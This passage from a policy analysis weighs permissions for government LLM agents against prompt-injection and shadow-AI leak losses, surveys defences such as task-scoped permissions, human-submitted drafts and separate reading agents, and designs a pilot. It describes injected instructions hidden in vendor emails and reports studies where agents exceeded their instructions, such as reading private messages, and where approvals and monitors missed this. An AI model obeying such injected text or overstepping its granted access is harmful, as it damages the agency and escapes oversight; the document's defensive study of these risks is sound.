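If the department connects these agents to internal records, a hijacked agent could do much more harm, and the authorizing official should then review the approval again. Under the January strategy, however, an impatient program manager could call that review a blocker and take it to the board.

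The Army rejected NIPRGPT, a chatbot that had IL5 approval and worked mainly from uploaded documents, yet a year later the department approved agents with much the same access plus the open web. The agents used a better model, the Army had its own replacement for NIPRGPT, and the department's leaders had since made speed a priority. These differences may explain the two decisions better than any change in the estimated risk of injection.

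Neither set of officials published an estimate of injection losses or of the work at stake, so outsiders can't check how they weighed the two. The technical details of NIPRGPT's accreditation are controlled unclassified information (CUI).

### A monthly example

An official could start by comparing the tool's value with its expected losses, as in this example with invented numbers. An office has 10,000 tasks a month that a language-model tool might help with, each worth $20 in staff time. With broad permissions, the tool handles 80% of them, and the office expects to lose $100,000 a month to prompt injection. With tight permissions, the tool handles 50%, and the expected loss falls to $20,000.

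The restriction prevents $80,000 of injection losses a month. It also removes the tool's help from 3,000 tasks, which costs $60,000. If staff do those tasks by hand, the restriction saves a net $20,000 a month.

Now suppose that staff take 1,000 of the 3,000 tasks, or 10% of all tasks, to outside chatbots. They recover $20,000 of work, but each of these tasks has a 10% chance of causing a leak that costs $500, so the office should expect to lose $50,000 to leaks.

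| | Broad permissions | Tight permissions, no outside use | Tight permissions, 10 points move outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of work done with AI | $160,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 |
| Expected injection loss | $100,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected loss from outside leaks | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Net value | $60,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 |

The restriction now costs $90,000 (the $60,000 of lost work plus $50,000 of leaks, minus the $20,000 that staff recover) and still prevents only $80,000 of losses. The office would be $10,000 a month better off with broad permissions.

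Each percentage point of tasks that staff move to unapproved chatbots represents 100 tasks. This shift adds $5,000 in expected leak losses and recovers $2,000 of work, for a net cost of $3,000. The restriction starts with a $20,000 advantage, which disappears when the shift reaches about 6.7 percentage points (20,000 ÷ 3,000).

That is about 667 tasks, or 22% of the 3,000 that the restriction blocked. The official can therefore simply ask whether staff would take more than about one in five of the blocked tasks to an outside chatbot. They probably wouldn't if the tasks need internal records or changes in an agency system, because an ordinary outside chatbot can't do those either. They might if the tasks need only the open web.

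Restricting the approved tool cuts its injection losses by $80,000 but also its usage by 3,000 tasks. An official judged only on breaches of the tool would therefore restrict it, while one judged only on usage would not. Neither would need to know how many tasks had moved to unapproved chatbots.

### Rare disasters

An expected loss of $100,000 a month could come from many small incidents or from one enormous loss every few decades. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but an agency can absorb frequent small losses much more easily than the exposure of a whole region's deployment plans.

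Rare disasters are also easy to leave out of the comparison. Suppose broad permissions add a one-in-1,000 chance each month of a $50 million loss. Avoiding that risk raises the monthly benefit of tight permissions by $50,000 to $130,000, well above their $90,000 cost. If the chance is one in 10,000, the benefit rises by only $5,000 to $85,000, and broad permissions are still the better choice.

The office couldn't use its own records to tell these two cases apart. Even if the chance of the disaster were one in 1,000 each month, the office would have about an 89% chance of going ten years without it, so the official could learn very little from a clean record.

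FDD suggests that an agency identify the outcomes it can never permit and design the system so that they can't happen, an approach borrowed from the Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre. For the supply office, this might mean that no tool can have both access to deployment data and a way to send messages out, however the sum comes out for ordinary tasks. The official could then use expected losses to decide on the less dangerous permissions. The method prevents only disasters that someone has thought of, so FDD would pair it with monitoring and human oversight.

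Outside chatbots can cause rare disasters too. If staff paste in enough parts lists and schedules, a breach at one chatbot company could expose far more than $500 worth of information at once. An official who counts rare disasters from prompt injection should also consider those from outside chatbots.

### Guessed inputs

The example's conclusion depends heavily on the leak figures, which nobody has measured. If the chance of a leak is 8% per task instead of 10%, the two options come out equal. At 4%, the expected cost of a leak equals the value of the work, so moving a task outside brings no net gain or loss. At 1%, the restriction costs only $45,000, and outside use makes the restriction look like a better choice. A 10% chance is probably far too high for a single prompt to a major chatbot company, although a leak of CUI could also cost much more than $500.

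The injection losses are almost as uncertain. They depend on how many attacks the office faces, how many succeed and how much harm each one does. Published tests help estimate only how many succeed, and they go out of date quickly. If a better model cut both injection losses to a fifth, the restriction would prevent $16,000 of losses but still remove $60,000 of work, making it a bad choice even if nobody used an outside chatbot.

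The official needs to estimate the share of tasks that staff would take to unapproved tools, which survey figures on shadow AI don't directly provide. About 27% of the government professionals in the Thomson Reuters survey said they used unsanctioned tools. If each of them took one task in 20 to those tools, only about 1.4% of all tasks would move. The official should also count only the outside use that the restriction causes, because staff who would use ChatGPT under either set of permissions add the same loss to both options.

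### Should an official count rule-breaking?

When officials count the use of unapproved chatbots as a reason to loosen restrictions, they give a better tool to offices whose staff break the rules and leave tight permissions on offices that comply. Once staff understand this, they can break the rules to bargain for wider access.

An authorizing official who knows that staff will probably paste documents into ChatGPT, but ignores those leaks because staff shouldn't be doing it, will underestimate the harm that a restriction does. Officials already account for staff who click on malicious links, even though staff shouldn't do that either.

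The result also depends on whether the official counts the $20,000 of work that staff recover by breaking the rules. If the official counts the leaks but not this work, the calculation starts to favor loosening the permissions at 4 points instead of 6.7, so refusing to reward rule-breaking would make the official loosen them sooner. If the official counts neither, the calculation always favors restriction, however many documents staff paste into outside chatbots.

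The official should probably count both, but estimate them for the whole agency so that no single office gains by misbehaving. The official should also check whether something cheaper than wider permissions would reduce outside use. If a short course or a better approved model cut the shift to outside use from 10 points to five, the restriction would cost $75,000 a month instead of $90,000. It would then be worth keeping if the remedy cost less than $5,000 a month.

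## Which arrangements give staff more use while limiting the damage?

For most office work, the best compromise between a read-only tool and one that acts freely is probably a tool that prepares changes for a person to submit. It removes most of the typing, and no change takes effect until someone has looked at it. Other arrangements limit the damage in different ways, and an office can combine them. Under almost all of them, though, planted text can still distort the content of the work.

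### Permissions for one task

With task-based permissions, software grants the tool only the access each request seems to need, then withdraws it. For a pump order, the tool might be able to read stock records and vendors' emails for an hour, but not open personnel files or send email. The administrator can then offer a wider range of access overall, because an injected instruction can use only the access granted at the time.

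Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested the idea on invented tasks at a fictional company, with 15 permissions weighted by how dangerous they were. Limiting each department to the permissions its role could need removed 28% of the weighted exposure, compared with granting every permission. Adding a small language model that chose permissions for each task raised this to 84%, though that figure also counts permissions the model removed by mistake. The small model left 21 of 100 test tasks missing at least one permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 reduced that to 11, but granted more access that the tasks didn't need. Neither model met the target Noyan had set in advance, which was for fewer than 10% of tasks to be missing a permission.

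If an officer can request a missing permission, the task needn't end, but each request adds another approval. An attacker may also be able to influence which permissions the model grants. If an officer pastes a vendor's email into the request, a hidden line could persuade the model to grant too much. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) therefore let a model propose short-lived permissions but have fixed rules check them before they take effect. They argue that text from a document should not have the same authority as the user to choose where data go.

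### Drafts that a person submits

A drafting tool can fill in the order form and write the notices, but the officer reads everything together and submits it. This saves most of the 15 minutes of work that the officer does by hand with a read-only tool.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of this arrangement, though on files rather than forms. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, they built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, succeeded 99% of the time with this system and 98% without it. The system cut interruptions from 0.9 per task to 0.4, but that count leaves out the final review, so the total time people spent checking may have fallen by less.

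The agent also received 11 tasks in which a routine-looking command secretly did damage, such as a formatting script that deleted files. It noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it took the damage for a normal part of the job, but the user could still have rejected the changes.

Holding changes back doesn't stop leaks through web requests, so the office also has to limit where the tool can send data.

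### Separate agents for reading and acting

Another approach, used by CaMeL and FIDES, separates the model that reads untrusted text from the model that acts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several other versions, all following the rule that untrusted input must never trigger a consequential action.

In one of their patterns, which would help with the vendor who hides a rival's lower price, a separate model reads each document and returns only a tightly limited answer, such as a number. If a separate model read each vendor's email and returned only a price and a delivery date, a hidden line in one email could misstate that vendor's own bid but couldn't remove anyone else's. The officer would lose any other details, such as a remark that the pump is refurbished.

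*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that looser versions, including CaMeL, fix which actions run and in what order, but not the values that go into them.

In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) try to restore the flexibility that fixed plans lose. Their reading agent watches the acting agent and sends it short hints about the next step. They limit the length of the hints because, in their experience, hijacking the strongest models takes a long injection. They report that the design kept task completion high and prevented injection attacks in tests on software repairs and office-style tasks. However, a length limit is weaker than a rule that forbids an action, because someone may find a short injection that works, and a lie such as "Vendor B is cheapest" already fits in a hint.

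### Actions that staff can undo

An office could let a tool make changes without asking permission, as long as staff can reverse them. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for a full reversal: someone must have saved the earlier state, the user must be able to restore it without another person's help, and outsiders must not have seen or acted on the change. Moving an internal meeting can meet all three conditions, but sending an email to a vendor can't, even if the sender later deletes it.

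These conditions rule out many uses. Waghmare and Sufi's catalogue includes 203 software tools that do more than read data, and they provisionally put 115 of those in the least reversible class. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of AI agents misusing files and found that 40% of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to report a disaster than a mistake they quickly fixed.

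If a colleague edits a file after the agent does, undoing the agent's change by restoring the saved copy also deletes the colleague's edits. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, software could merge the two versions when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

They also replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce the number of approvals. Their system would have required 1,904, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before every change. But it covered all 29 harmful actions they could identify, while the simple rule covered 18. The difference came from treating web requests as a possible way to send data out once the agent had read something. That rule is worth copying even without the rest of the scheme.

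### Trained users and less sensitive data

Training doesn't make it safe to give staff wider permissions, because even a trained officer can't see instructions hidden as white text on a white background. Experience doesn't clearly make people check more closely. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic study in which new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole instead of each step, which may help them catch an agent's mistakes more than a single well-disguised instruction.

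The case for widening permissions is better where the data are less sensitive. A tool that can open only public documents can't leak controlled unclassified information unless staff upload it. If the office prevents such uploads, the tool could safely have web search and perhaps outgoing mail. The office would also have to watch for harmless facts that become sensitive in combination. No published trial seems to have compared offices that widened access on either basis.

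### Does human approval work?

Several of these arrangements rely on people reading before they approve. Most of the evidence on whether people do this comes from coding agents, which frequently ask for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

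Most requests are harmless and an attentive user would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than requests, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. During each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, though part of the decline may be because people who click quickly reach 50 requests sooner. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an officer placing a real order, but the rejection rate was low enough that permission requests still look like a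 poor safeguard.

An automated check, in which a second model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Requiring approval from both the check and the person would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than the check alone. Anthropic was arguing for turning the check on by default, but it also reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes.

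In one experiment, people did better with fewer and clearer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on every action approved 40% of these seven. The figure falls to 32% without a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone allowed and many users would welcome.

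Yan's participants therefore stopped well over half of the unwanted actions, while Anthropic's testers stopped about one in seven. The two tests differ in many ways, but much of the gap is probably because Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, each of which described in plain language what would happen.

Letting people set rules in advance didn't help. Some of Yan's participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

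*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software staff about permission requests. 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they check more closely when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so an office could keep staff attentive by asking only about those.

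In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial products and found that users often had to choose between constant permission requests and an automated reviewer they could neither inspect nor control.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that approval requests name the recipients and the attachment instead of asking whether to continue. For the pump purchase, the request could list the vendor, the price and the number of bids received. Ordinary software should count the bids in the mailbox, because a hijacked model could leave one out.

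### "Untenable" at the Agriculture Department

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference on 21 October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because government no longer has the resources. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and then report back. IPM Newsroom's *USDA lost 24,000 workers under Trump, hurting critical resources for farmers* reports that the department had lost about 24,000 workers.

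Rojas attached conditions, saying that agents should have minimal privileges and a minimal role, and should run alone only where an agency has a sound risk framework, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event and favoured keeping people involved.

Rojas is probably right about routine approvals. If people catch 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests, an agency loses little by dropping most of those requests, and staff can use the time to review the few that matter. But a shortage of reviewers doesn't make unreviewed actions safer, and reporting back afterwards is enough only for actions that staff can undo. If an agency has nobody to check actions that can't be undone, it should keep the tool from taking them, as Rojas's condition about minimal privileges also implies.

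### Measures against outside use

An agency can also try to reduce the use of outside chatbots directly. Evidence that any of the usual measures works is thin.

Blocking chatbots stops staff from using them on work computers but not on private phones, so it probably works best alongside an approved tool that does the same job as the blocked ones. The connection logs also show who tried to reach a blocked chatbot.

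Monitoring can detect leaks, as it did at CISA, but only after the text has left the agency. A tool that warns staff before they upload text would be more useful. Close monitoring may also lead staff who feel watched to use devices that the agency can't monitor.

Almost everyone recommends training. The Center for Internet Security advises governments to combine it with an acceptable-use policy, human approval and regular log reviews, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*. Experts quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine also recommend training, but neither article gives figures on whether it reduces leaks. The State Department now teaches new foreign service officers which AI tools to use and how not to use them, Will reports. This should at least help staff who don't know an approved tool exists.

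A quick way to request features has better indirect support, because slow access procedures were a common reason for workarounds in the research on office security. An office could promise an answer within ten working days, even if the answer is no. The difficulty is having enough capacity to handle the requests. The Library of Congress invites its staff to propose AI experiments, and its director of digital strategy says it often gets more proposals than it can support. If an office gets too many requests and stops answering them, staff could be more annoyed than if they had no way to ask.

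If staff could report their use of unapproved chatbots without being punished, an officer could admit to pasting a parts list into ChatGPT. The agency could then ask the company to delete the list, and could learn which missing feature had led the officer there. A similar, long-running scheme in US aviation generally spares pilots a fine or suspension if they report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

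Amnesty may weaken discipline, because staff who expect forgiveness have less reason to follow the rule, and colleagues who put up with the weaker tool may feel foolish. The aviation scheme doesn't fully resolve this, because it covers only unintentional violations, and an officer who pastes a document into a chatbot usually means to. A narrower amnesty could cover a prompt first report about unclassified material, with full penalties for repeated or concealed use. Nobody appears to have tested this for chatbots, but it seems worth trying, since the agency currently learns about, and so punishes, very few of these leaks.

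### Risk-adaptive access control

All of these permissions are fixed in advance to some degree. Risk-adaptive access control, which the NSA promoted in the 2000s, would instead use software to decide each request separately. The software estimates the risk from the user, the device, the network, the data and current threats, then compares it with the limit set by policy. If the risk is over the limit, the software checks whether the mission need is great enough to justify access anyway. For example, a supply officer who normally can't open another unit's stock records could do so when a ship is about to sail without a pump it needs.

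The idea suits a department that has to balance usefulness against risk, but it proved hard to apply. The software needs a number for the risk of each request, and serious leaks are too rare to show whether the numbers are right. Mission need is no easier to measure, because the person asking usually knows it best and has a reason to exaggerate. The software also needs trustworthy, up-to-date inputs from many systems. An authorizing official has to answer for thousands of decisions made by formula each day.

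Language-model tools make the estimate harder still, because an attacker's chance of success changes with every model version and depends on text that nobody has read. A cruder version is still practical, in which the software tracks a few facts it can verify, such as whether the tool has read outside mail in this session, and tightens the tool's permissions if it has. An official could also write down in advance what extra access staff get in an emergency, who can declare one and when the access expires.

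### A pilot

An authorizing official could test the drafting arrangement in 20 supply offices over 12 weeks. Ten randomly chosen offices would get a tool that searches the records for the current order, has a separate model read each vendor's email, and fills in the form for an officer to submit. This tool couldn't send mail or open arbitrary web addresses. The other ten would keep a read-only tool running the same model.

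*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of least privilege should count wrongly refused actions, user burden and delays, as well as attacks prevented. The official could record the following.

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed | Orders finished, time per order, and errors found by reviewers who don't know which tool the office used |
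| Review time | Minutes spent checking and correcting each draft |
| Blocked actions | Every refusal, and whether the officer really needed the action |
| Injection test results | Share of planted instructions that the tool follows, and share of the resulting bad drafts that officers catch |
| Outside chatbot traffic | Connections and upload volumes from work computers, plus an anonymous survey about phones |

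Testers would plant harmless instructions in emails from invented vendors, and the ordering system would stop any test order before it went out. Staff should know that tests will happen but not when. If none of 300 planted instructions works, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%, though a new kind of attack could succeed more often. To test the officers, the pilot could include 60 drafts with a plausible mistake, such as a missing bid. If they caught 36, their estimated catch rate would be 60%, give or take 12 percentage points. The tests should continue into the last weeks, when officers have approved enough drafts to become careless.

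The official should set the limits before the pilot starts. For example, the tool might have to save at least eight minutes per order after subtracting review time, and lack a needed permission in fewer than 10% of orders. Any real leak of CUI would end the pilot.

Traffic to outside chatbots needs the most careful interpretation, because twenty offices are too few to detect a small change and because this pilot, unlike a staggered rollout of web search, adds something an outside chatbot can't do anyway. If that traffic stays the same while orders go faster, the official has a good reason to keep the tool but should find another way to reduce outside use.

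If officers miss most of the mistakes planted to test them, the official shouldn't count their review as a safeguard. Ordinary software could do some of the checking instead, for example by blocking an order when the form lists fewer bids than the mailbox received.
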